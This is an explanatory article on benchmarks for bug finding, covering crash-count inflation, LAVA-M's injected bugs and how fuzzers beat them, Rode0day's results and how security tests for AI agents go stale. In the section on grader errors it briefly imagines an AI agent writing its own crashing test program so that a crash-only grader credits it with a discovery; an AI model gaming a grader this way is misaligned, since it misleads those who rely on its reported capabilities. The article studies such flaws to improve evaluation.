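# Injected Bugs and Real CVEs as Ground Truth for Testing the Cyber Capabilities of AI Agents, and How Such Benchmarks Go Stale

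## What ground truth means in a test of bug finding

A benchmark for bug finding is a fixed set of programs, with scoring rules, on which researchers compare tools that look for flaws in software. For most of the past decade those tools were fuzzers, which run a program on masses of generated inputs and watch for failures. More recently they have included AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to read code, run it, look at the result and try again. To score either kind of tool fairly, the makers of a benchmark need to know beforehand which bugs its programs contain and what triggers them. This knowledge is the benchmark's *ground truth*. The makers can get it by putting bugs into a program on purpose or by using bugs that people have already found, fixed and disclosed.

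If a fuzzer runs on a program for a day and reports nothing, the program may have no bugs, or the fuzzer may have missed them. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a sound fuzzing method can find nothing when the target has few bugs. An empty result counts as a miss only if the program is already known to contain a bug. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), for example, gives AI models programs with confirmed vulnerabilities, and on 13 of its challenges none of the three models tested triggered one. Those results count as failures because the vulnerabilities were confirmed; otherwise, they would not show whether the models had missed bugs or there were none to find.

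### The basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a bug that affects security, such as one that lets a malicious file overwrite the memory of the program that opens it. A *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and its number gives everyone the same name for the flaw. Many disclosed bugs never get a CVE. A *known vulnerability* has already been disclosed, usually with a patch, while a *zero-day* is still unknown to the software's maintainers.

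Memory bugs often do no visible damage. A program can read one byte past the end of the space reserved for some data and carry on running. Testers therefore compile the program with *sanitizers*, checks that stop it and report the error when it misuses memory. A *proof-of-concept input* proves that a bug exists by triggering it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, produces one for each vulnerability it finds. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test in which AI agents reproduce known vulnerabilities, reports that OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016.

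The *grader* is the automatic check that determines whether an attempt counts as a success. A lenient grader might run the submitted input and accept any crash. A stricter grader can also run the input on a repaired copy of the program and reject it if that copy crashes too, since the input has probably triggered a different bug.

### Why crash counts mislead

A hypothetical photo viewer has four bugs, all known to the testers. One bug crashes the viewer whenever a caption is longer than 200 characters. Fuzzer A finds this bug early and produces 900 crashing files, each with a different overlong caption. A single length check in the viewer would stop all 900 crashes. Fuzzer B produces only three crashing files, but each triggers a different bug. A wins 900 to 3 if the testers count crashes, while B wins 3 to 1 if they count bugs.

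The detection rate is the number of known bugs that a tool found, divided by the number of known bugs in the program:

detection rate = known bugs found / all known bugs

A found one of the four bugs, or 25 percent, and B found three, or 75 percent. Calculating these percentages requires knowing that the viewer contained four bugs in total. If it had contained 300, B's three would have been 1 percent.

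Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) go further in *Magma*, arguing that fuzzers cannot be compared at all when the set of bugs is unknown. That seems too strong when two fuzzers run on the same version of the same program, since we can still see which found more bugs, whatever the total. The argument works better against comparing results from different dates. Once maintainers have patched the bugs the first fuzzer found, a second fuzzer tested on the newer version has fewer left to find.

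Open-ended tests of AI agents have the same gap. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best model found 116 unique bugs across 12 targets and the runner-up found 56. The runner-up found 14 new bugs in the last third of its budget, so there was more to find. Nobody knows whether 116 is most of the bugs in those targets or a small part of them.

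A list of known bugs, however, can't measure false alarms. A report of something not on the list may be wrong, or it may be a real bug that everyone had overlooked. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) therefore measures only recall, the share of known bugs that a tool finds. Measuring precision, the share of a tool's reports that are correct, would require a different ground truth, such as labelled findings on code with no known vulnerabilities.

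### Two surveys of practice

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found problems in the experiments of every one. Only about a quarter of the papers counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs, after using a rule of thumb to discard apparent duplicates. Fourteen measured code coverage, or how much of a program's code the inputs exercise, which can increase even if the fuzzer finds no new bugs. The median paper tested seven real programs, usually picked by hand, and few papers used the same ones.

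They then checked the rules of thumb against a real program, *cxxfilt*, a small utility that turns the garbled function names in compiled code back into readable ones. Two fuzzers, AFL and a refinement of it called AFLFast, produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classed as unique because each run took a sufficiently new route through the code. Developers had since fixed most of the underlying bugs, so Klees and colleagues built 812 versions from the program's later history, ran every input on each one, and noted which change stopped each crash. They counted two inputs as the same bug if the same change stopped both from crashing the program.

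Nine bugs accounted for all but about a hundred of the 57,142 inputs. One bug accounted for 31,103 of them and another for two. The inflation also affected the comparison between the fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes, a difference that chance could hardly explain (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but it found only slightly more bugs, and that difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

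A rival rule, which fingerprints the last few function calls before a crash, did better, with 595 fingerprints for the nine bugs. But about 16 percent of the fingerprints matched more than one bug, so keeping one crash per fingerprint could have discarded a real bug as a duplicate. These figures come from a single program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* still scores models by distinct crash signatures, a unit that may well be open to the same inflation.

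Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) examined in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers in computer security) whether researchers had taken the advice. They drew 150 papers at random from 289 that leading conferences had published between 2018 and 2023. In this sample, 61 percent used no benchmark. The most popular benchmark, used in 17 percent, was LAVA-M, a set of automatically injected bugs that by then had a poor reputation. The fuzzers were tested on 753 different targets, 76 percent of which appeared in only one paper. Almost two thirds of the papers included no statistical test, even though fuzzing results vary randomly from run to run.

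Many papers offered new CVEs as evidence instead. Fifty-nine of the 150 claimed at least one, for a total of 662, and Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of them:

| What became of the CVE | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged by maintainers | 145 | 43% |
| Still "reserved", with details withheld | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by maintainers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid (disputed, duplicate or not a bug) | 37 | 11% |

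The 43 percent is a minimum, because some of the reserved entries may be valid. Excluding the reserved entries raises the share to 58 percent, which is still low for evidence the authors chose themselves. In 14 cases the bug was in a project that its developers had abandoned years earlier or that hardly anyone used.

MemLock, one fuzzer in the survey, was credited with 26 CVEs. Six CVEs from that work referred to a single bug in a small JavaScript engine, and the engine's maintainers never acknowledged it. Schloegel and colleagues reran MemLock against plain AFL on three programs and traced the crashes to their causes. MemLock produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three bugs, while AFL found four.

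Even a valid CVE has limited use as ground truth. It proves that a tool found a real bug in software where nobody had planted any. It doesn't show which bugs the tool missed, and the researchers chose where to look.

### Injected bugs and disclosed bugs

The first reason to use *injected bugs*, also called synthetic bugs, is that well-documented real ones are scarce. In 2016 Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues noted in *LAVA* that an earlier team had needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-annotated historical bugs with inputs to trigger them. Buying new exploitable bugs was hardly practical either, since prices started in the middle five figures for each one. An automatic injector can supply bugs in bulk. Whoever runs it knows where each bug is and which input triggers it, and can discard the set after use and make another. Being able to replace the set mattered to Dolan-Gavitt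 and colleagues because they expected tool builders to tune their tools to any public bugs.

A planted bug may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make. Klees and colleagues saw merit in both planted and real bugs, but leaned toward *real bugs*, the ones developers introduced by accident in older versions of real programs, because their realism is easier to trust. Hazimeh and colleagues argue more firmly that real programs are the only source of real bugs, and that a benchmark needs a variety of them.

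Lists of real bugs are biased too, because they contain only what somebody managed to find. The dataset behind *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* comes from bug bounties, hired penetration testers and a company's own engineers, and each of these sources tends to find some classes of vulnerability more than others. A tool that detects 80 percent of the listed bugs could do much worse on those nobody has found yet. A list of injected bugs may also be incomplete, since the host program may have undiscovered bugs of its own. In both cases, the detection rate measures only the share of known bugs that a tool finds. A survey of hardware fuzzing, also titled *SoK* (2026), recommends that benchmarks combine documented real bugs with reproducible injected ones and supply both the faulty and the fixed version of each design.

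### How a test goes stale

A worn-out benchmark matters beyond research because AI developers and governments use cyber scores when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Wang and colleagues list Claude, Kimi and GLM among the models whose developers report CyberGym results in their system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany a release. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, and Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that only authorized security researchers would get access. The British government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for two models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A developer may release a dangerous model with too little protection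 if the score understates its abilities, and defenders may needlessly lose access to a useful tool if the score overstates them.

Security tests also go out of date faster than most. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that these tests go out of date as fast as people disclose and patch vulnerabilities. They cite the intrusion-detection datasets of the early 1990s, which were obsolete within two years of release, though researchers kept using them for more than a decade.

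A test is *saturated* when scores are so close to the attainable maximum that the test no longer separates systems. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), most of the remaining information then comes from the few items that are still difficult and that models have not seen in training.

*Overfitting* to a benchmark means making gains that come from the test's peculiarities and do not carry over to other programs. Klees and colleagues predicted this would happen with any fixed set of programs that became popular, and suggested that benchmarks combine a stable part with one that changes often. Overfitting in AI models need not involve the test's own bugs. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize that training on the format of security challenges is enough to raise a score.

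*Contamination* means that the test's answers, or material that reveals them, were in the model's training data. Disclosed bugs are especially prone to it because the patch, and often a detailed write-up, is public. A bug first disclosed after a model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends, avoids the problem for that model, but later models may have been trained on the public material.

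*Build decay* occurs when old software no longer compiles or runs because its tools, libraries or download addresses have changed. Poor packaging can cause the same failures even in new software. When Schloegel and colleagues tried to repeat the experiments on Firm-AFL, a fuzzer from 2019, its source code would not build, and they got only 9 of 11 targets running because configuration files for the other two were missing.

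Finally, there are *errors in labels or graders*. The list of bugs may contain a wrong entry, or a check may accept bad attempts or reject good ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a small test program with a bug of its own. When the test program crashes, a grader that checks only for a crash credits the agent with a discovery. For repairs, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) kept the model fixed, changed the benchmark's set-up, and got different results. It also found a persistent gap between the rates at which a model's patches passed the proof-of-concept check and the developers' own tests. These errors are usually present from the start, but they matter more as agents improve. If 5 tasks in 100 are impossible to pass, they hardly affect the comparison while the best agent solves 20. Once the best agents solve 93, they account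 for 5 of the 7 tasks left unsolved.

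## LAVA-M, a test set of automatically injected bugs

LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) is a program that plants memory errors in the source code of C programs. Researchers at New York University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Northeastern University presented it in 2016. They used it to make LAVA-M, a set of four small Linux utilities with 2,265 planted bugs. Fuzzer developers soon began using LAVA-M to show that their tools had improved, and the best score rose from about 2 percent in 2016 to 99.9 percent in early 2019.

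Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wanted bugs that were easy to produce and replace, occurred throughout a program's run, and sat among ordinary code. Each bug also had to come with an input that proved it existed. Almost no other input should trigger it, because anyone who ran the program would find a bug that fired all the time. The team hoped to release new bugs at regular intervals.

### How LAVA injects a bug

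LAVA runs a program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes, a technique called taint analysis. For each byte, it counts how many of the program's decisions the byte has influenced. It also measures how much calculation lies between the input and each value in the program. LAVA uses these measurements to find bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, such as a field in a file header that it loads and then ignores. Changing those bytes leaves the rest of the run as it was.

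LAVA then looks for a later point in the same run where a wrong value would do damage, such as a function call that takes a memory address. It adds code that saves the idle bytes when the program reads them and, at the later point, checks whether they hold a preset value. If they do, the added code changes the address, and the program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Otherwise, the program behaves normally.

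Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program and runs it on a copy of the input file that contains the value meant to trigger the bug. The bug counts as valid only if the program crashes with an error typical of a memory overflow. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues also ran the altered programs on the original input files, and none crashed.

The LAVA paper gives an example of a bug injected into *file*, a utility that identifies a file's type. The input to *file* was *ls*, the program that lists a directory's contents. LAVA added code in one part of *file* to save the first four bytes of the input, and code in another part to check whether those bytes spell "lava". If they do, the added code greatly changes an argument to a function that reads a document header, and *file* crashes. Replacing the first four bytes of *ls* with "lava" triggers the bug.

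Each attempt to inject a bug into *file* took about 16 seconds. On *tshark*, a network analyser with more than two million lines of code, an attempt took about nine minutes because every new bug required recompiling the program. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried 2,000 candidates in each of four programs, and the share that worked ranged from about 10 percent to 53 percent. From these rates they estimated that LAVA could inject almost 400,000 bugs into the four programs.

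That estimate relies on a generous way of counting. Two bugs count as different if LAVA saves the bytes at a different point or causes the error at a different point, even when the same input bytes trigger both. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues defend this by arguing that a tool has to analyze a different path through the program for each bug. The bugs could also be tightly clustered, as in *readelf*, a utility that displays the structure of compiled programs, where all the candidates involved 2 of the 12 source files.

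The list of injected bugs was also not quite complete, because LAVA's added code sometimes contained accidental bugs. The tools under test found some of these, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove them and repeat the runs.

### What the 2 percent covered

The first test set, LAVA-1, consists of 69 copies of *file* with one bug in each. Some bugs trigger on a single value and others on any value in a range. A fuzzer found none of the 12 single-value bugs, but more than three quarters of those with the two widest ranges.

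LAVA-M puts many bugs into the same program. Its four programs are *base64* (encodes and decodes data), *md5sum* (computes and checks file fingerprints), *uniq* (removes repeated lines) and *who* (lists logged-in users). Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues used only the simplest kind of bug, because the more varied kinds in LAVA-1 interfered with one another when they shared a program. Each of the 2,265 bugs is a memory overflow that triggers when four particular bytes of the input hold a particular value. *Who* contains 2,136 of them, because it reads a binary file with many fields that it barely uses.

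Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran two tools, which they did not name, on each program for five hours. One was a fuzzer, which found 16 bugs. The other found 27 using symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that would send the program down a given path. Two of the bugs were found by both tools, so together they found 41 of the 2,265 injected bugs, or 1.8 percent.

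Later accounts overstated this result. NYU Tandon announced in *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder* that "many popular bug finders detect merely 2 percent" of vulnerabilities. CIO called them "essentially useless" in the headline of *The truth about bug finders*. Yet the figure came from two tools in what Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues called a preliminary evaluation, and it depended heavily on the program *who*, where the tools found only 18 bugs. In the other three programs, they found 23 of 129, or 18 percent.

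Dolan-Gavitt told Military Embedded Systems that people he asked had generally expected the tools to find 10 to 20 percent of the bugs. He took the low rate as a sign that finding bugs is very hard, not that the tools were very bad. Without *who*, the rate would have been within the range people expected.

### How fuzzers solved LAVA-M

Dolan-Gavitt, who blogs as moyix, released both test sets in October 2016 in *The LAVA Synthetic Bug Corpora*. Over the next three years, a series of new fuzzers did much better on LAVA-M. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) described a fuzzer designed to locate and match "magic bytes", the fixed values that a program checks for at certain places in its input. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) reported a much larger improvement, and *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) found all but two of the listed bugs.

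| Program | Listed bugs | Two tools combined, 2016 | Steelix, 2017 | Angora, 2018 | REDQUEEN, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *uniq* | 28 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| *base64* | 44 | 14 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| *md5sum* | 57 | 2 | 28 | 57 | 57 |
| *who* | 2,136 | 18 | 194 | 1,443 | 2,134 |
| Total | 2,265 | 41 (1.8%) | 272 (12%) | 1,572 (69%) | 2,263 (99.9%) |

Angora also triggered 103 bugs that were not on the list, and REDQUEEN triggered 337. LAVA had injected these too, but its creators had left them off the list because they could not trigger them. REDQUEEN scored about 115 percent when these bugs were counted. Chen and Chen also found that LAVA's creators had mistakenly altered *md5sum* in a way that made it crash on every input. As a result, an earlier fuzzer, VUzzer, had no valid score on that program.

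These bugs are very hard to find by random guessing, because only one of about 4.3 billion possible four-byte values works. AFL, the popular fuzzer that many others build on, found 10 bugs in the whole set when Chen and Chen ran it for five hours per program. But the program contains the right value, because it has to compare that value with bytes copied unaltered from the input.

REDQUEEN exploits this by watching the comparisons that a program makes. It looks for one side of a comparison in the input file, replaces it with the other side, and runs the program again. This works because even a failed comparison exposes the value needed to trigger the bug. REDQUEEN needed at most about 25 minutes per program.

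LAVA's method made this weakness hard to avoid. It selects bytes that the program copies unchanged and otherwise ignores, because LAVA can set them to any value without disturbing the run. The property that lets LAVA produce a working trigger for each bug also lets a fuzzer find one. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues recognised part of the problem in 2016, when they warned that the form of the trigger could favour certain tools. They recommended a mixture of forms for a full evaluation, but LAVA-M has only one.

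By March 2018 Dolan-Gavitt thought the set's "shelf life" was nearly over. Writing as moyix (2018), he reported in *Of Bugs and Baselines* that plain AFL could find nearly all the bugs in three programs if given a list of constants from each program. With a few more adjustments and 24 hours, AFL-based fuzzing found 81 percent of the bugs in *who*. Angora was the only published tool that did better than AFL did with such a list. He concluded that he and his co-authors had misjudged the set's difficulty.

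Angora's score also misled people about why Angora worked. Angora's main new idea was to use gradient descent, an optimization method from machine learning, to adjust an input step by step until it satisfied a condition in the program. Chen and Chen argued that copying magic bytes alone could not find many of LAVA-M's bugs, because the program calculates some of the compared values from the input.

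*When Results Are All That Matters* (Zeller, 2019) describes how Kai Greshake, a student at Saarland University, set out to improve on Angora and found that the first input it tried almost always satisfied the condition already. Angora had made that input by copying the magic bytes. From the same starting point, random search did about as well as gradient descent on LAVA-M. Chen and Chen had compared gradient descent with other methods, but their version of gradient descent also copied magic bytes. When asked, they agreed that a fuzzer that could copy the bytes to the right place would solve the condition immediately. Zeller still considers gradient descent promising, but LAVA-M provided almost no evidence for it.

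Some of this progress carries over to real software. Real file formats also contain magic bytes, and a fuzzer that can't get past them never reaches the code behind them. Aschermann and colleagues used REDQUEEN to find 65 new bugs in real software, counted by cause rather than by crash, and received 16 CVEs. REDQUEEN also covered the most code in eight real utilities, although in two of them its lead over one other fuzzer could have been chance.

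The evidence for Angora is more mixed. Chen and Chen reported 175 unique crashes in five real programs, against 41 for AFL, but crash counts can be badly inflated. Another group later found that AFL did better than Angora on some real vulnerabilities over 24 hours. Neither result resembles the gap on LAVA-M, where Angora found well over a hundred times as many bugs as AFL. Even so, many later studies used injected bugs in their evaluations, as *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes.

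### How the injected bugs differ from real ones

In *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2020) compared 587 bugs from LAVA-M with 80 CVEs, all memory errors, from 40 real software products. They also examined bugs from Rode0day, a recurring contest whose organizers injected new bugs with a successor of LAVA, and from the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest between automated systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Security experts wrote the CGC bugs by hand, in small programs made for the purpose.

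They reproduced each bug and traced the conditions an input must satisfy to trigger it. They then classified the values in those conditions and checked whether the program had transformed the input first, for example by converting a character to a number.

| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | CGC | Real CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs examined | 587 | 1,963 | 119 | 80 |
| Compared value is a signed 32-bit integer | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
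| Compared value is a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Compared value is a text string | none | 3% | 29% | 26% |
| Program transforms the input first | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |

The zero in the last row is evidence against Chen and Chen's explanation of Angora's success, at least for the bugs in this sample. It also helps explain why copying works so well on LAVA-M. If a program transforms its input before the comparison, the value a fuzzer reads there may not appear anywhere in the file.

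Triggering a real bug also tends to take more than reaching the right line of code. Geng and colleagues give the example of CVE-2009-2286, in which a program copies text into a 128-character buffer. Ordinary inputs run the same code without trouble, and only text that is too long causes an overflow. A LAVA-M bug, by contrast, crashes the program once the four bytes match, with no further condition.

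Injected bugs did better on some other measures. LAVA-M contains only overflows, but overflows made up 76 percent of the real vulnerabilities in the five most common classes of memory error. In the CGC set they made up only 12 percent. LAVA-M's host programs were also about as complex as the real software. They averaged 8.6 on a standard measure of branching, compared with 8.1 for the real software and 5.2 for the hand-written CGC programs.

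To test whether the differences affect scores, Geng and colleagues made three altered versions of LAVA-M's *base64*. One had a more realistic mix of character, string and integer comparisons, another had added transformations of the input, and the third had both changes. They ran AFL five times on each version and on the original, for five hours each time.

The realistic mix of comparisons made the bugs much easier to find, since a single character has only 256 possible values. With the transformations alone, AFL found nothing, but it had found so little in the original that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.212). With both changes, AFL's result fell between those two and was significantly better than on the original (p = 0.005), so the more realistic bugs were easier for AFL overall.

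This small experiment, which counted unique crashes from one fuzzer on one program, shows that the form of the bugs can change a score considerably. Finding out whether a more realistic LAVA-M would have ranked the fuzzers differently would have required running Angora or a similar tool on the altered versions as well.

### Whether fresh bugs solve the problem

One argument for bug injection is that LAVA can replace a stale test set with a new one. This was the original plan, and it protects against one kind of staleness. If all of LAVA-M's bugs were replaced, a tool that had stored the published triggering inputs would gain nothing from them. That would be an advantage when testing AI models, whose training data may include those inputs.

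It would do little against REDQUEEN, which never relied on those files and instead reads the required value from the comparison while the program runs. A new value in a new place should therefore be about as easy to find as the old one. Rode0day was an attempt at renewal, but the table above shows that the form of the bugs changed little. Its organizers made the final check more complicated by combining several groups of input bytes, but 87 percent of the compared values were still 32-bit integers, only 8 percent of the bugs involved a transformation, and triggering a bug still required no particular state beyond the final check.

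A renewed test set therefore needs different kinds of bugs as well as new locations for them. Dolan-Gavitt seems to have agreed, since his 2018 post announced work on new injection techniques along with new test sets. LAVA's early results suggest that this is difficult. 52 percent of attempted injections worked when the program barely altered the chosen bytes and they influenced few of its decisions, but none worked when the longest chain of calculation between the input and the chosen value was ten or more steps.

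AI agents can also read source code, so they could find LAVA's bugs by recognizing the code it adds. Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, found that in all 69 LAVA-1 programs the bug was at a call to the same helper function, which LAVA had added. Fuzzers of that period did not use the function's name, but an agent could recognize it immediately. New bugs would be just as easy to recognize if they used the same helper function.

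### Other ways of planting bugs

EvilCoder, also from 2016, removes code instead of adding it. It looks for places where a user's input reaches a sensitive function and removes the safety check in between, as if a programmer had forgotten it. But Kashyap and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the result is a real bug, so a bug-finding tool that reports nothing may be right.

Apocalypse (2018) generates the code for its bugs by program synthesis, an automatic search for code that satisfies stated conditions. It was designed to produce bugs deep enough to challenge both fuzzers and symbolic execution tools.

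Kashyap and colleagues built Bug-Injector to test static analysers, which look for bugs in source code without running it. It inserts bugs from templates of known bug types at points where a recorded run of the program meets the template's conditions. Two leading analysers, Clang Static Analyzer and Infer, found none of the bugs in LAVA-1. On 591 programs made with Bug-Injector, Clang found 72 percent of the injected bugs in its faster mode and 64 percent in its deeper one, while Infer found 46 percent. The templates came from the two tools' own documentation and tests, so many of the misses were bugs that a tool could detect in a short example but not inside a larger program. Users can change the form of the bugs by adding new templates, so Bug-Injector counters staleness better than new LAVA bugs do.

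Mutation analysis makes the most varied changes. It alters small pieces of code throughout a program, such as by reversing a comparison or deleting a function call, and checks how many of the changes a tool detects. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) made 141,278 such changes in seven programs, using about four years of processor time per fuzzer. The best fuzzer, AFL++, detected 8.8 percent. The changes resemble real mistakes fairly well, since 71 of 100 recent CVEs corresponded to a change of this kind. However, some changes don't affect what the program does, and others may have no input that triggers them. Nobody knows how many of the 141,278 changes a perfect fuzzer would detect, so the scores are useful for comparing fuzzers but not for measuring how close any of them is to that limit.

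## The Rode0day experiment, injected and real bugs in the same programs

Rode0day was a monthly contest in which teams searched programs for injected bugs. It began in May 2018, and in the first year the organizers injected thousands of bugs into more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders (Fasano, 2019, *Rode0day*). The contest's archive later supplied most of the test programs for *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, a study that Joshua Bundt, Andrew Fasano and three colleagues presented in June 2021. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets. The fuzzers found most of the injected bugs but none of the real ones, although other people had publicly reported at least 50 real bugs in three of the programs.

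Three of the five researchers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, William Robertson and Tim Leek, had helped create LAVA, the tool that injected most of the bugs in the study, so they had little reason to want a result that made injected bugs look unrealistic. Still, the fuzzers had a much worse chance of finding the real bugs than the result alone suggests.

### How the study worked

Each month the organizers released new *challenges*, their name for programs with injected bugs, and the teams looked for inputs that would crash them. Code42's blog post *Fuzzing for known vulnerabilities with Road0Day & LAVA* describes the writer's first steps with an early challenge, which came with source code and a single sample file containing little but the letter A. When the writer added a second file, AFL reached a part of the program it had not reached before. Other challenges came only as compiled programs, whose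 source code the organizers released after the contest.

The archive contains 55 challenges but only 12 programs, because the organizers often injected several sets of bugs into the same program. Bundt and colleagues tried all 55 challenges and chose 16, built from 10 programs that included *file*, the network analyser *tcpdump*, the database SQLite and a JavaScript interpreter. They also used the four LAVA-M programs, for a total of 20 targets.

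Most of the Rode0day bugs came from newer versions of LAVA. Unlike the original LAVA's bugs, some passed the saved input bytes from function to function, as ordinary code would, instead of keeping them in one central store. Others triggered only if three separate groups of input bytes satisfied a formula. For comparison, one challenge had four bugs from Apocalypse, the program-synthesis tool, and another had four handwritten bugs.

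The eight fuzzers included AFL, its successor AFL++, Angora and QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution. The experiment did not include REDQUEEN, which had found nearly all the bugs in LAVA-M, because the shared computing clusters did not provide the special processor feature or administrator rights it needed.

Bundt and colleagues ran eight experiments. One used a default set-up and another used LAVA-M. In the rest, they ran the fuzzers without a list of constants, without source code, on 64-bit versions of the programs, with more processors, and for 7 or 28 days instead of 24 hours. Some fuzzers could not be run in every experiment. The runs took 733,000 hours of processor time, or more than 83 years on one processor.

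A separate program monitored each fuzzer and recorded when it first triggered each bug. The fuzzers produced 7.3 million crashing inputs. Because every injected bug has its own number, the researchers could match those inputs to 3,421 bugs without relying on a rule of thumb to spot duplicates.

### What a list of constants did for AFL

Across all the experiments, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs in the 16 Rode0day challenges, including every bug in nine of them. QSYM found the most bugs in ten challenges, although its lead in two of those could have been due to chance. Angora typically found about twice as many bugs as the runner-up on *tcpdump*, but it generated no new inputs on four other challenges. The injected bugs were therefore good enough to show differences between fuzzers, and no fuzzer was best on every challenge.

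Giving AFL a *dictionary* mattered more than most of these differences. A dictionary is a list of values for a fuzzer to insert into its inputs, and the researchers made theirs by automatically extracting the constants from each compiled program. In the 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. For the simplest LAVA bugs, the extracted constants included the trigger value.

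Dolan-Gavitt had already reported this weakness in LAVA-M in 2018. The newer bugs were meant to be harder but worked much like the old ones. About five in six of those LAVA put into the 16 challenges still depended on a single group of input bytes. The high scores probably reflect this similarity rather than tuning by fuzzer developers. Geng and colleagues noted in 2020 that few published tools had used Rode0day, because it was so new.

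The dictionary's effect also makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. According to Bundt and colleagues, most fuzzing papers don't report whether they used one. On injected bugs, a new fuzzer could look like a breakthrough or a modest improvement over AFL, depending on whether AFL was given a dictionary, a text file that takes almost no effort to make.

### Why three values were little harder than one

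The bugs that depend on three groups of input bytes were an attempt to fix this. One published example, a bug in *tcpdump*, has the following condition:

x × y − z = C

Here x, y and z are numbers from different places in the input, and C is a constant that LAVA chose for this bug. The intended solution used three four-byte values, all made of printable characters. A fuzzer that guessed the three values independently would have almost no chance of finding a working combination.

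Several fuzzers found a much simpler solution by setting two of the three values to 0 or 1. If x and y are both 0, the condition becomes −z = C. If y is 1 and z is 0, it becomes x = C. Either way, only one value still has to match, as in the original LAVA bugs.

Angora typically found this bug in about 100 seconds and QSYM in a little over two hours. AFL found it only in the seven-day runs, after a median of about three days, so the formula did slow down a fuzzer that cannot solve equations. The researchers thought AFL eventually succeeded probably because the dictionary contained C.

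Bundt and colleagues measured difficulty by the median time fuzzers took to find a bug, and split the programs into easy and hard at five minutes. The median was 60 seconds in the easy LAVA-M programs, about 240 seconds in the easy Rode0day programs, and about three hours in the hard Rode0day programs. The hand-written bugs were about as difficult as those from the improved LAVA. The four Apocalypse bugs took longer, but four bugs in one program are too few to support much of a conclusion about the method.

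Three hours is still short compared with a fuzzing experiment, which usually lasts a day, so a competent fuzzer would find most of these bugs well before the end. Bundt and colleagues concluded that LAVA-M and the easy Rode0day programs were too weak for future evaluations of fuzzers.

### Fifty real bugs that nobody found

The challenges were built on slightly outdated versions of real programs, and people had since reported bugs in three of them, *file*, *tcpdump* and SQLite. Bundt and colleagues counted at least 50 such reports and expected their fuzzers to find some of those bugs along with the injected ones.

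| Program | Injected bugs | Injected bugs found | Reported real bugs | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *file* | 72 | 72 | 4 | 0 |
| *tcpdump* | 76 | 59 | 28 | 0 |
| SQLite | 56 | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 204 | 155 (76%) | 50 | 0 |

The counts of injected bugs found combine all fuzzers and all experiments, including the runs of up to 28 days. The fuzzers with the highest and lowest scores on the injected bugs both found none of these real bugs, so a fuzzer's score would have been useless for predicting how many of them it would find.

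The result surprised the researchers, since fuzzers find most of the bugs that people report today. Other academic fuzzers had originally discovered the real bugs in *file* and SQLite. To see how close their fuzzers had come to the bugs, Bundt and colleagues collected proof-of-concept inputs for 35 of the 50 and checked that the inputs still worked on the versions in the challenges. They then recorded which blocks of code the programs ran on those inputs. A block is a stretch of code without branches, so the program runs it from beginning to end.

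Fourteen of the SQLite bugs had inputs, and these ran 10,454 blocks. Across all experiments, the fuzzers never reached 3,507 of those blocks, or 34 percent. In *file*, the four inputs ran 1,831 blocks, and the fuzzers missed only 13, or 0.71 percent.

These percentages are a rough guide to how close the fuzzers came. The SQLite figure combines the blocks of 14 inputs, so we can't tell from it how much code was missing for any particular bug, and the fuzzers could have come much closer to some bugs than to others. The *file* results show that a fuzzer can reach over 99 percent of the necessary code and still find nothing if it can't satisfy the condition that guards the rest. For two of the *file* bugs, the obstacle was a comparison of text strings.

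### Distance from easily reached code

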